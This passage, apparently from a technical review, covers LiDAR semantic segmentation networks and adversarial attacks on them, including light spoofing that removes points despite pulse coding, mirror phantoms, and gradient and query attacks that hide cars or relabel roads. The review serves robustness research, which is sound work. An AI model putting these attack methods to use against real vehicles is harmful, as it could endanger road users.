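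These percentages are shares of points, not of cars. If 72% of a car's 500 points are labeled "ground", 140 points keep some other label, and a later stage of the software might still find an obstacle. The simulation also merged the new clusters into the scan without deleting the points behind them, so it left out the shadows that real objects cast. The attack also weakened over time. Against PointNet, success at hiding a car fell from 83% over five scans to 55% over 30, and success at changing the road fell from 78% to 36%.

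### The road tests

Zhu and colleagues then put real objects beside a parked car and drove towards it with a roof-mounted LiDAR. They report success rates above 90%, but these rates are for one network, PointNet, and nearly all come from one parked car in one place.

| Test of hiding the parked car | Scans | Car points labelled as ground |
|---|---|---|
| Approach from behind | 70 | 97.7% |
| Approach from several directions | 210 | 96.0% |
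| Objects slightly out of place | 69 | 96.0% |
| Road signs and a billboard instead of cardboard | 65 | 95.8% |
| Another car passing | 76 | 72.3% |

The 490 scans provide less evidence than 490 independent scans would, because successive scans from one drive are nearly alike. A single passing car reduced the success rate by about 25 percentage points, and public roads usually have more traffic. Attempts to make the network label road as vegetation succeeded on only 71% to 72% of the points, at speeds from 8 to 40 km/h.

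The attack also weakened at close range. In the first test, the network missed the parked car completely in 44 of 47 scans from more than 10 m away, but in only 12 of 23 closer scans. (The paper gives the total number of complete misses as 54, but these figures add up to 56.) In the remaining scans, the network still labelled five to ten points "vehicle". Detection within 10 m might come too late to prevent a collision, because a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 9 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², even with no delay before braking.

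Zhu and colleagues also attacked two object detectors that begin by separating foreground from background points. When simulated objects were added to ten KITTI scenes, Apollo missed 77% of the vehicles and Frustum-PointNet missed 87%. Segmentation errors can therefore affect detectors that output only bounding boxes.

### Sensors with random timing and coded pulses

Until 2023, researchers had tested attacks with light mostly on a single sensor, an older 16-beam model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, examined nine sensors. On the old one, they could inject more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern, compared with about 200 in earlier work. That is enough to imitate a complete nearby car, so the attack no longer depends on the detector ignoring occlusion. But of the seven sensors on which they measured injection, only this one allowed such control.

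Many newer sensors vary when they fire each pulse, originally to avoid interference from other LiDARs. An attacker therefore cannot predict when the echo is due, and a timing error of 100 nanoseconds shifts the false point by 15 m. On the five sensors with this feature, the standard deviation of the shift ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m, which spreads the points of a false car along the beams. Other sensors use pulse coding, also called fingerprinting, in which they send a recognisable pattern of pulses and ignore echoes without it.

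Sato and colleagues simulated how both features affect detectors. Without random timing, false cars fooled five detectors trained on KITTI 80% to 100% of the time. With it, the average for each detector fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data made an even larger difference. One detector still reported the false car every time after training on nuScenes, but only 16% of the time after training on data from the company Waymo. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from ten points, which made it easy to fool by adding false points but harder to fool by removing real ones.

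Pulse coding gave little protection against false cars. Attackers could still inject about 100 false points into the one coded sensor in the study, and their success rate fell by only 3% on average.

An attacker who only wants to remove points does not have to match the sensor's timing, because enough false pulses make the sensor record random distances in the attacked directions. With this method, Sato and colleagues made five real vehicles disappear from Apollo's detections for more than ten seconds. They also simulated drives at 40 km/h towards a hidden car. When the attack began 18 to 20 m before the car, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs with three of the four sensors, including one with random timing, but never crashed with the pulse-coded sensor.

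That exception lasted about two years, until Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported a variant that removed at least 96% of the points in the attacked directions despite pulse coding (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). Against a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, the original removal method succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m from the obstacle, roughly its braking distance. In a separate test, a car driven by the open-source software Autoware crashed into a mock-up of a parked car.

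More complex codes would help, but eye safety limits the total light a sensor may emit. Dividing the same energy among N pulses reduces the range by a factor of about √N, so using four pulses instead of one would roughly halve it. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) presents a method meant to recover the scene from the complete recorded signal, because existing features do not reliably stop an attacker from hiding pedestrians.

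Researchers now distinguish between attacks that use light to add false points and those that use it to remove real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which adds false points to make a vehicle misjudge its position, acknowledges that its effect may be limited on sensors with random timing or coded pulses. Removal remains a threat on at least some of those sensors. It happens before any network processes the scan, so it should also deprive a segmentation network of points it needs, although these studies did not test one.

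### Mirrors, mist and smoke

Pulse coding cannot expose an echo that really comes from the sensor's own pulse. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) introduced an attack with flat mirrors, which redirect a beam to a real object elsewhere. The sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line and records the distance

r = ‖x‖ + ‖q − x‖,

where x is the point on the mirror and q the point on the object. If the mirror is 8 m from the sensor and the object is 6 m from the mirror, a copy of the object appears 14 m away in the direction of the mirror. According to Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, such phantoms made a real vehicle brake for nothing.

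The mirror leaves other traces. It is opaque, so no direct echo can come from behind it, and every straight line from the sensor to the phantom crosses the mirror's surface. The light also strikes the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, the phantom's echo has 64% of the power it would have without that loss. Bouferroum and colleagues use these traces to filter out the false points.

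An attacker can also remove echoes without sending any light. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered important parts of a scene with material that absorbs near-infrared light, so those surfaces disappeared from the scan. They targeted the software that estimates a vehicle's position, and the estimate drifted noticeably when only a few regions were missing.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, studied water mist and smoke, which have no fixed shape. They scanned a real car through mist and found that 57% to 64% of the points on its front disappeared. They then trained a generator on the recordings and added artificial mist and smoke to scans from KITTI and nuScenes. They kept only the nearest point in each direction so that the new points hid the ones behind them.

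When Zheng and colleagues added mist to the scans, the detectors missed 83% to 95% of the cars they had previously found. When they added smoke, the detectors missed 76% to 93%. These rates probably overstate how many cars disappeared, because a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one with an IoU above 0.7, so a car with a slightly misplaced box counted as missed. The measurements of lost points come from a real car, but the detection results come from edited scans. Mist and smoke would be conspicuous on a road and harder to control than a board or a sign.

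### Knowledge of the site and other sensors

The objection that such attacks demand too much preparation applies with some force to Zhu and colleagues, who recorded scans of the site in advance with a similar sensor and needed repeated access to the network's outputs. They argue that an attacker could obtain the same type of vehicle, but a private company's network may be harder to copy than PointNet. Small errors in the objects' positions also reduced success on SemanticKITTI, from 83% to 61% for hiding a car in the worst case they tested. The attack did much better in the road test with misplaced objects, but that test covered only one scene.

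Evidence is mixed on how well an attack on one network works on another. The 20 patterns failed to transfer in 2020, but *Adversarial robustness analysis of LiDAR-included models in autonomous driving* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports good transfer between detectors for physically constrained points added above a car. Mirror phantoms and removal by light avoid most of this difficulty because they do not depend on the weaknesses of a particular network, though they do depend on the sensor and a clear line of sight.

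A second objection is that a car with cameras and radar would notice that its sensors disagree. Zhu and colleagues accept that combining sensors is the most obvious defence, but point out that an attacker could target the other sensors too. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) does this by coordinating false signals to the camera and the LiDAR. Sometimes altering the LiDAR data alone is enough. Yang and colleagues hid cars from detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras. Zheng and colleagues tested one such detector, which missed 95% of cars in mist, the highest rate for mist in the study. They describe adding mist only to the point clouds, so the detector apparently failed despite having clear camera images.

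A second sensor therefore helps only if the network gives it enough weight when the two disagree. Nearly all of this evidence concerns detectors, and a segmentation network that combines sensors could behave differently.

Comparing the physical results is also difficult. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that attacks using physical objects are hard to reproduce because researchers use different hardware and set-ups. They proposed a common test framework and transferred simulated attacks to a real LiDAR, but again for detection. Recent work on segmentation has largely returned to edited data. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing both detection and segmentation, attacks segmentation networks by changing the range image directly. Bouras and colleagues list physical objects among the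 possible threats to segmentation, but their own attack is also digital.

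## Transformers, pretraining and real-time networks, 2022 to 2026

Most of the networks described so far combine each point with others in a fixed ball, window of pixels or block of cells. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, instead uses the points' features to compute how much each point should influence another. Transformers have reached the highest scores on nuScenes, but many are slow. Other recent networks give up some accuracy to process scans as fast as the sensor produces them.

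### Attention between points

The central operation of a transformer is attention. Small learned layers turn the features of each point into three lists of numbers, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The output for point i is a weighted sum of values:

f′_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d).

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and the fraction is a softmax over the matching scores q_i · k_j / √d. Suppose a point on a person's arm has a score of 2 with a point on the person's chest, 1 with itself and 0 with a point on the road. The softmax converts these scores to weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the output consists mostly of the chest point's value.

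Comparing every point with every other point in a scan of 120,000 points requires 14.4 billion scores per layer. Early point transformers therefore compared each point only with a few nearest neighbours, which brought back the slow neighbour search of PointNet++ and KPConv. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Point Transformer V3* that neighbour search took 28% of the running time of the previous version, PTv2, and that encoding the neighbours' relative positions took another 26%.

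### Point Transformer V3

Point Transformer V3 (PTv3) orders all the points in one list so that points close together in space are usually close together in the list. It then cuts the list into pieces instead of finding exact neighbours.

The order comes from a space-filling curve, a path that visits every cell of a grid once. PTv3 rounds each point's coordinates to a cell, as voxel networks do, and computes the cell's position along the curve. For the simplest curve, the Z-order curve, it interleaves the binary digits of the cell's coordinates. In two dimensions, cell (3, 1) has the binary coordinates 11 and 01, which interleave to 1011, or 11 in decimal. Its neighbours (2, 1) and (3, 0) are close to it on the curve, at positions 9 and 10, but cell (4, 1), which also touches it, is at position 33.

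PTv3 reduces the effect of such jumps by using four orders: the Z-order curve, the Hilbert curve, and a version of each with the axes swapped. The Hilbert curve keeps neighbours together better than the Z-order curve does. In the example, swapping the axes puts (3, 1) and (4, 1) at positions 7 and 18, half as far apart as before.

After sorting the points, PTv3 cuts the list into patches of, for example, 1,024 points. If the last patch is too short, PTv3 fills it with points from the neighbouring patch. Attention runs only inside each patch, which requires about 123 million attention scores per layer for a full scan instead of 14.4 billion. Different layers use different orders, so two points that one curve separates may share a patch in another layer. A sparse convolution before the attention supplies information about relative position.

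Wu and colleagues accepted less exact neighbourhoods because they expected scale to matter more than detailed design. Training on several datasets had already raised a sparse convolutional network from 72.2% to 77.0% mIoU on the indoor dataset ScanNet, 1.6 points above PTv2 trained from scratch. On nuScenes scans, PTv3 took 44 ms with patches of 1,024 points and 45 ms with patches of 4,096. PTv2 took 146 ms with only 16 neighbours and used ten times as much memory as PTv3. Widening a convolution slows a network much more. Increasing MinkowskiNet's kernel width from three cells to seven raised its time from 48 ms to 337 ms.

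### WaffleIron

Both PTv3 and the voxel networks depend on sparse convolutions, which few software libraries and processors support well. In *Using a Waffle Iron for Automotive Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Puy, Boulch and Marlet (2023) built a network from ordinary 2D convolutions and small point-wise networks instead. Their network also ran on AMD graphics cards, for which they knew of no efficient implementation of sparse convolution.

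WaffleIron keeps a list of features for every point throughout the network. Each layer flattens the cloud onto a plane, divides the plane into square cells and averages the features of the points in each cell. It applies 2D convolutions to the resulting image, then adds each cell's result to the features of the points in that cell. A small network then processes each point separately. The first layer flattens along the vertical axis, the next two along the horizontal axes, and the cycle repeats.

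A single projection would put points from many different objects in the same cell. A view from above merges a person with the branch over their head, while a view from the side separates them but may merge the person with a wall across the street. Alternating between the three planes lets later layers distinguish points that one projection has mixed.

WaffleIron scored 70.8% on the SemanticKITTI test set, the second-best result in the paper's table, 0.4 points behind an improved version of Cylinder3D.

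### VaViT

Image transformers are usually simpler than PTv3. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into squares, turns each one into a list of features called a token, and compares every token with every other. *VaViT* (Puy, Samet and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to LiDAR almost unchanged.

VaViT first computes features for each point from its nearest neighbours. It then divides the ground into 0.5 m squares and merges the points above each occupied square into one token by taking the maximum of each feature channel. This leaves few enough tokens for attention to cover the whole scene at once. Finally, VaViT combines each token's output with the earlier features of each point above that square, so a person and the road under their feet can have different labels.

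On the nuScenes validation set, with one pass per scan, VaViT scored 81.3%, PTv3 scored 78.9%, and LitePT, a lighter successor to PTv3, scored 80.7%. When Puy and colleagues replaced VaViT's transformer with a convolutional network of similar size, its score fell to 77.9%. The same change lowered the score by only 1.1 points on SemanticKITTI and 0.2 on the Waymo dataset, so the benefit of global attention varies considerably between datasets.

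Making VaViT larger barely changed its scores. With 21, 86 and 304 million weights, it scored 80.6%, 81.3% and 81.0% on nuScenes, and 67.6% on SemanticKITTI at all three sizes. Pretraining the largest version on Waymo raised its SemanticKITTI score to 69.3%, which suggests that the amount of labelled data had limited the score, at least for the largest network.

### Pretraining and the height shortcut

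Unlabelled scans are much cheaper than labelled ones. In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from unlabelled data, usually by solving a task drawn from the data itself, and researchers then add a small amount of training with labels. One common method, self-distillation, changes the same point cloud in two ways. The network learns to produce for one version the features that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the other.

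A network can do well at such a task without learning anything about objects. If the two versions differ only in rotation about the vertical axis and in which parts are missing, each point has the same height in both, so a network that outputs only height would solve the task perfectly. But it would give the same features to a car's bonnet and a person's waist, because both are about a metre above the road. Withholding the height is difficult because the network needs the coordinates to find neighbouring points.

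*Sonata* (2025) attributed the unreliable features of earlier pretraining mainly to what it called the geometric shortcut, in which a network relies on height and the direction a surface faces. It measured reliability by linear probing, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a single linear layer on labels. A network that had learned little more than height would do badly on this test.

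*Concerto* (2025) used photographs, which offer cues that are harder to reduce to geometry. It combined self-distillation on point clouds with a second task, predicting image features from the points. According to the paper, the resulting features were better than the joined outputs of separate image and point networks. The method can also use point clouds without matching photographs.

*Lang3DSeg* (Kokenoz, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) trained PTv3 on street scans without human labels and deliberately kept height in the input because it helps to separate the classes. An image model labelled camera pictures from text prompts such as "traffic cone", and the researchers transferred these labels to the LiDAR points. Points on a wall behind a car often landed inside the car's outline in the picture, so the program kept only the points in front of the first gap in depth larger than 2.5 m. The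 trained network scored 52.8% on nuScenes and 41.4% on SemanticKITTI, well below the 78.9% and 66.2% that PTv3 trained with human labels scored in the VaViT tests.

### HARP-NeXt, RaSFNet and HiPFuse

Like FRNet, three recent networks combine points with a 2D grid. *HARP-NeXt* (2025) is designed mainly for speed. Its points and range-image pixels exchange features at four stages, but each stage has only one block of layers instead of the several in FRNet.

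The block reduces computation by splitting a convolution into two steps. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution with 128 channels in and out has 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. HARP-NeXt first filters each channel separately, which takes 9 × 128 weights, and then mixes the channels at each pixel, which takes 128 × 128. The total is 17,536, about an eighth as many. The program also creates the range image on the graphics card instead of the main processor. On a desktop card, preparing a nuScenes scan takes 3 ms and labelling it takes 7 ms.

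Chen's RaSFNet, from October 2026, is designed to preserve the differences between points that share a pixel. The first of its three parts describes each point by its offset from the centre of the points in its pixel, measured along the beam and sideways from it. The second reads the image row by row, reversing direction each time, with Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary of a sequence. The third uses distance to set how much information each point takes from its pixel. Removing the third part lowered mIoU on SemanticKITTI by 2.7 points, more than removing either of the others. RaSFNet's accuracy still depends heavily on distance, falling from 77.5% within 5 m of the sensor to 25.4% between 50 and 60 m.

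*HiPFuse* (Wu, Vosselman and Lehtola, November 2026) is meant for the small computers in robots. It splits a map seen from above into layers by height, three of them for SemanticKITTI, so that a car and the branch above it can keep separate features. In a simple version of the network, adding the layers lowered mIoU from 64.3% to 63.2%. The layers raised mIoU, from 63.9% to 64.8%, only when the network also had additional training signals and position information.

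On a Jetson AGX Orin, HiPFuse processed 14.2 SemanticKITTI scans per second, faster than the sensor's rate of ten, and scored 63.7% on the test set. In the same comparison, HARP-NeXt processed 8.5 scans per second and scored 60.7%. But HiPFuse's IoU for people was 60.5%, compared with 77.1% for WaffleIron, which processed only 1.9 scans per second.

### Ten networks under one protocol

The scores above come from papers with different training methods. Abou Haidar and colleagues say they trained all ten networks in their September 2026 comparison from scratch, with the same optimiser, loss and basic alterations to the training scans. The table shows the eight networks for which they give merged-class results. "People" combines pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Speed is in scans per second on a desktop graphics card, including preparation time.

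| | nuScenes mIoU | People | Speed | SemanticKITTI mIoU | People | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTv3 | 78.4% | 82.8% | 4.1 | – | – | – |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1% | 78.3% | 100 | 65.1% | 64.2% | 76.9 |
| WaffleIron | 76.1% | 75.8% | 9.0 | 65.8% | 83.2% | 2.7 |
| FRNet | 75.1% | 75.7% | 12.2 | 66.0% | 55.6% | 11.6 |
| MinkowskiNet | 73.5% | 76.3% | 21.3 | 64.3% | 83.5% | 14.1 |
| CENet | 73.3% | 68.0% | 62.5 | 62.6% | 76.5% | 17.2 |
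| SPVCNN | 72.6% | 75.5% | 17.5 | 65.3% | 83.2% | 11.8 |
| SalsaNext | 68.2% | 71.1% | 76.9 | 55.9% | 48.1% | 27.8 |

PTv3 is 1.3 points more accurate than HARP-NeXt on nuScenes but 24 times slower. In the HARP-NeXt paper, Abou Haidar and colleagues measured 241 ms per scan for PTv3, of which 198 ms was preparation before the network started, such as sorting the points on the main processor. The remaining 43 ms is close to the 44 ms in the PTv3 paper, although the two tests used versions of different sizes. A faster sorting program might therefore remove much of the difference in speed.

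None of the networks ran fast enough on the Jetson to keep up with the sensors. SalsaNext came closest, taking 51 ms per nuScenes scan when scans arrive every 50 ms. HARP-NeXt took 71 ms on nuScenes and 120 ms on SemanticKITTI, where scans arrive every 100 ms.

FRNet's low score for people on SemanticKITTI, 55.6%, seems more likely to come from something specific to this training run than from a weakness of range images. CENet, an older range-image network, scores 21 points higher, and on nuScenes FRNet nearly matches MinkowskiNet. Merging classes is also an unlikely cause. Chen lists FRNet at 77.2% for people, 90.8% for bicyclists and 0.2% for motorcyclists on the same validation sequence. The merged class's IoU cannot be lower than the average of these three values, weighted by the number of points that belong to each class or carry its label. Motorcyclists would need at least 28% of the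 weight to bring that average down to 55.6%, which is implausible for such a rare class.

The comparison is also not fully independent, because the same team developed HARP-NeXt. The clean scores are identical to those in the 2025 HARP-NeXt paper, although the two papers describe somewhat different training settings. For Cylinder3D on nuScenes, all 16 class scores in the 2025 paper equal those that Puy and colleagues list as an existing result. A new training run is very unlikely to reproduce all 16, so at least that row probably comes from an earlier publication.

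### Test-time augmentation and scores that are hard to reproduce

Many published scores also depend on test-time augmentation (TTA), which makes several rotated, flipped or rescaled copies of a scan, runs the network on each and averages the probabilities for each point. This usually helps because a network may label the same car correctly in one orientation and wrongly in another.

PTv3's published nuScenes score was obtained with 12 such copies, each split into as many as eight thinner clouds, for up to 96 passes in total. In tests by Puy and colleagues on a data-centre graphics card, one pass took 59 ms per scan, while the full procedure took 5.7 seconds, which is too slow for use in a car.

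| nuScenes validation mIoU | One pass | With TTA |
|---|---|---|
| PTv3 | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| LitePT | 80.7% | 82.2% |
| VaViT | 81.3% | 81.6% |

VaViT ranks first with a single pass, but LitePT takes first place with test-time augmentation (TTA). Puy and colleagues think VaViT gains little from TTA because its attention covers the whole scene, whose structure stays the same when rotated.

Scores can be hard to reproduce, partly because papers often leave out details of these extra passes. Puy and colleagues describe PTv3's original SemanticKITTI result as known to be difficult to reproduce. They adapted the nuScenes settings and reached 68.8% with TTA and 66.2% without it. Some researchers report the score from the last stage of training and others from the best stage, which they can identify only by checking the validation labels. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Three runs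 of VaViT on SemanticKITTI scored 67.6%, 67.9% and 68.1%, and the paper's main table shows the highest. FRNet's 0.2-point lead over WaffleIron in the 2026 comparison is smaller than this spread.

Validation scores can also overestimate a network's accuracy. HARP-NeXt scored 65.1% on the validation sequence but 60.7% when Wu and colleagues submitted its released version to the SemanticKITTI test server for the HiPFuse comparison. Measured speeds also vary between comparisons. SalsaNext processed 15.6 SemanticKITTI scans per second on the Jetson in the HiPFuse comparison but 9.2 in the one by Abou Haidar and colleagues.

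### Attention, pooling and added points

The papers that introduced VaViT, HARP-NeXt, RaSFNet and HiPFuse include no tests under attack. The September 2026 comparison covers simulated weather, sensor faults and an unfamiliar city, but not deliberate manipulation. High accuracy on clean scans is weak evidence of how these networks would respond to points chosen by an attacker, though their designs suggest possible weaknesses.

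In attention, one point can outweigh many others if its key matches the other points' queries well enough. If all the other scores are equal, an added point takes half the weight in a patch of n points when its score is ln(n − 1) higher, which is 2.7 for 16 neighbours and 6.9 for a patch of 1,024. PTv3's larger patches therefore make it harder for an added point to dominate, but they also let it influence many more points at once. In VaViT, a point in an otherwise empty square creates a new token that can affect the whole scene in a single layer.

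PTv3 also depends on the order of its list. A point that crosses from cell (3, 1) to cell (4, 1) can move to a different patch. Adding a point in an empty cell near the start of the list pushes every later point back one place, so one point moves across each later patch boundary. With 1,024 points per patch, the effect is probably small, but it reaches parts of the scene far from the added point.

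Several of the new networks still use max pooling, which made PointNet sensitive to single added points. VaViT takes a maximum over each square, HARP-NeXt over each pixel and HiPFuse over each cell. This risk may be avoidable, since averaging worked about as well when Puy and colleagues tested both methods in an early version of VaViT. Averaging scored 63.5% on SemanticKITTI and the maximum 63.6%, and both scored 66.9% on Waymo.

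## Attacks compared across segmentation networks, 2021 to 2026

The early attacks on single objects did not show how much of a whole scene an attacker could relabel, or whether some segmentation networks resist attacks better than others. From 2021, several teams attacked different networks and compared the results. Every network lost accuracy, usually a lot, but their ranking depends heavily on the attack, its budget and how each program prepares its input.

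### Colour, coordinates and intensity

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021; not the FRNet team) attacked three networks that read raw points: PointNet++, RandLA-Net and ResGCN-28, which links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph. Most of their tests used S3DIS, a dataset of scanned rooms in which every point has a colour. The attacker had full access to the network and tried either to make it mislabel as many points as possible or to hide an object by getting its points labelled "wall".

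The study used two methods for each goal. The first was a form of PGD that ran for 50 steps with a fixed limit on the size of the change. The second adapted Carlini and Wagner's optimisation, running for up to 1,000 steps and penalising larger changes instead of setting a fixed limit.

Colour was easier to attack than position. ResGCN-28 labelled 85.9% of points correctly in unaltered point clouds of rooms. The optimisation attack reduced its accuracy to an average of 9.0% when it changed only colours and 27.6% when it changed only coordinates. The colour attack altered 1,635 of the 4,096 points in an average cloud, while the coordinate attack altered nearly all of them.

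With PGD, changing only colours reduced accuracy to 12.1% and moving only points reduced it to 16.5%, but doing both reduced it only to 31.1%. An attacker who may change both can always leave the coordinates alone, so the best combined attack must be at least as strong as the best colour attack, and the search must have failed to find it. Xu and colleagues explain that moving a point changes which points the network groups together. In one check, more than 88% of neighbouring points differed after the attack, so the gradient had been computed for neighbourhoods that no longer existed. Coordinates may therefore look less vulnerable than colour partly because gradients are a poor guide to moving points.

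The next table gives average accuracy when the attacks changed only colour. All three networks scored between about 83% and 87% on clean rooms.

| | Random noise | PGD | Optimisation | Size of change, PGD | Size of change, optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 77.3% | 19.1% | 7.9% | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| ResGCN-28 | 82.4% | 42.2% | 6.8% | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| RandLA-Net | 78.0% | 59.6% | 7.5% | 16.8 | 17.1 |

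Random noise of the same size as the optimised changes did little harm, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. The similar results in the optimisation column are weak evidence that the networks are equally robust, because the attack counted as finished once accuracy fell below 7.6%, the level of guessing among 13 classes. ResGCN-28 did better than PointNet++ under PGD, but PGD changed the colours of PointNet++'s input nearly three times as much. The optimisation attack defeated ResGCN-28 with a change less than a quarter the size of the one it needed for PointNet++, which suggests that ResGCN-28 is less robust.

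An object's shape gave some protection against attacks meant to hide it. The optimisation attack made all three networks label more than 90% of the points on windows, doors, bookcases and boards as "wall". On PointNet++, the figure was only 38% for tables and 18% for chairs, which are shaped very differently from a wall. Shape gave less protection on RandLA-Net, where the attack changed the labels of more than 80% of table and chair points.

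RandLA-Net was the only network the researchers attacked on outdoor data, the coloured scans of Semantic3D. The attack cut its accuracy from 98.3% to 16.0%, while random noise cut it to 79.3%. In separate attacks, they also made the network label about 95% of the points on cars as vegetation and 85% as man-made terrain, a class that includes paved ground.

A LiDAR on a car normally records intensity instead of colour. Xu and colleagues did not attack intensity, because they judged that colour carries more information. But colour was easy to attack because changing it leaves each point in the same neighbourhood, voxel and pixel. The same is true of intensity, so the gradient should be a reliable guide for attacking it too.

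The harm that changing intensity could do depends on how much a network relies on it. Intensity is one number per point, whereas colour is three, and a network can already tell a person from a road by height and shape. An attack on intensity would probably cause the most confusion between flat surfaces at similar heights, such as road, parking area and sidewalk. None of the attacks compared below changes intensity alone, so this is a guess.

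### Six networks and three manipulations

Mahima and colleagues moved the comparison to street scans, attacking six networks on 500 scans, about 12% of the SemanticKITTI validation set. They trained PointNet and PointNet++ themselves and used published weights for the other four.

The attacks that moved points were FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD that also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. The iterative attacks ran for 40 steps and subtracted a penalty for total displacement from the loss to make the changes less conspicuous. The perturbation budget ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, or 1 to 9 cm if it is in metres like the dataset's coordinates. Another attack added points by copying those with the largest gradients and moving the copies with PGD. The removal attack deleted the points with the largest gradients in ten rounds.

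The table shows the robustness score at the strongest setting of each manipulation. The score is the mIoU under attack divided by the mIoU on clean scans, so a score of 1 means no loss.

| | Points moved by up to 0.09 (PGD) | 9% added, moved by up to 0.9 | 9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.600 | 0.404 | 0.609 |
| PointNet++ | 0.477 | 0.806 | 0.726 |
| PolarNet | 0.454 | 0.708 | 0.623 |
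| SPVCNN | 0.440 | 0.899 | 0.785 |
| MinkowskiNet | 0.398 | 0.916 | 0.801 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.292 | 0.591 | 0.663 |

Mahima and colleagues conclude that Cylinder3D is the most vulnerable network overall, but this depends on how the results are weighted. Three of their six sets of tests moved points, and Cylinder3D did worst in those, while PointNet did worst when points were added or removed. If the three manipulations are weighted equally, the published averages come to 0.69 for PointNet and 0.70 for Cylinder3D.

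A ratio also doesn't show a network's accuracy on clean data. PointNet scored 14.6% mIoU on SemanticKITTI in the original benchmark, and Cylinder3D scored 65.9% on the validation sequence in its own paper. With those clean scores, the ratios for moved points would leave PointNet at about 9% and Cylinder3D at about 19%, so PointNet would still be less useful despite its better robustness score.

Moving points reduces segmentation performance most for road, sidewalk and terrain. A likely reason is that these classes differ only slightly in height, and a 9 cm shift is most of the height of many kerbs. The attack's objective probably contributes too. The attack raises the average loss over all points, and a large share of those are on the ground, so the gradient mostly favours changes that mislabel the ground. A car 50 m away contributes almost nothing to that average. Mahima and colleagues accept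 that hiding vehicles may require a targeted attack, so the smaller drops for vehicles are weak evidence that vehicles are safe from attack.

Removing points barely affected the labels of the remaining points. In four of the six networks (PointNet++, MinkowskiNet, Cylinder3D and SPVCNN), the score on those points stayed near 1. The losses in the table come almost entirely from counting deleted points as errors. MinkowskiNet's score fell by 20% although the attack deleted only 9% of the points. This suggests that the attack deleted a larger share of the points in rare classes, which count as much toward mIoU as common ones.

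The deleted points were scattered over the scan, so most of their neighbours survived. The result shows only that the damage does not spread to the remaining points. An object whose points were all deleted would still be missing from the segmentation.

Added points changed the labels of the original ones, and the size of the effect fits how each network combines points. When the limit on how far the added copies could move rose from 0.1 to 0.9, PointNet's score fell from 0.81 to 0.40, Cylinder3D's from 0.73 to 0.59, PolarNet's from 0.89 to 0.71 and PointNet++'s from 0.94 to 0.81. All four take a maximum over points, which a single added point can set. The scores of MinkowskiNet and SPVCNN, which combine points without a maximum, hardly changed.

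Adding 9% to a scan of 120,000 points means nearly 11,000 false points, more than the roughly 6,000 that researchers have injected with light, even into an old sensor.

### The rescaled coordinates

PointNet and PointNet++ were least affected by moved points. Mahima and colleagues attribute this to the code they used for these two networks, which rescales the coordinates before the network reads them. The result therefore may not mean that reading raw points is safer than using voxels.

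Dividing every coordinate by 80 m fits a whole scan between −1 and 1. A 9 cm shift then changes the network's input by about 0.001, compared with 0.09 for a network that takes coordinates in metres. The first layer of the network with rescaled input would need weights about 80 times as large to react as strongly. Training seldom produces such weights unless fine detail is essential, so the network probably learns to rely on coarse shape.

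The resistance is real in that fewer labels change, but it comes from the rescaling step in preprocessing. It may also have the same cause as PointNet's poor accuracy, since a network that is insensitive to differences of 9 cm also has trouble detecting a kerb. Testing this would require training PointNet on coordinates in metres and attacking it again, which the study did not do. Rescaling also gave PointNet no visible protection when the attacker used PointNet's gradients to add or remove points.

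### When a weaker attacker does more damage

Mahima and colleagues tested no networks that use range images, and their attacks would have been a poor test of such networks. According to *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), projecting the points onto an image often removes much of the effect of changes computed in 3D, because rounding to pixels distorts them.

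*LiDAR-SHIELD*, from October 2026, avoids this by changing the values in the range image directly. Its main target is LENet, which scores 64.7% mIoU on clean scans from SemanticKITTI. PGD reduced this to 43.9%, 38.3% and 34.7% with budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These budgets apply to the image values and are not in metres. Networks of this type usually standardise each channel first, so if distances had a standard deviation of 12 m, for example, a budget of 0.3 would correspond to 3.6 m.

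The same framework also includes an attack that uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for photographs. It begins by adding vertical stripes to the image, each with the full budget added or subtracted. It then repeats a simple trial:

1. Choose a square at a random position and a random sign for each channel.
2. Set the change inside the square to the full budget with that sign.
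3. Run the network, and keep the new square only if the result is worse for the network than before.

The squares shrink as the search goes on. The attacker needs only the network's output scores, so zero or misleading gradients don't affect the attack.

Square Attack reduced LENet's mIoU to 19.5% with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 1,000 trials. PGD, with the same budget and full access to the gradients, reduced it only to 38.3%. Even with a budget of 0.5, PGD did less damage than Square Attack did with 0.3.

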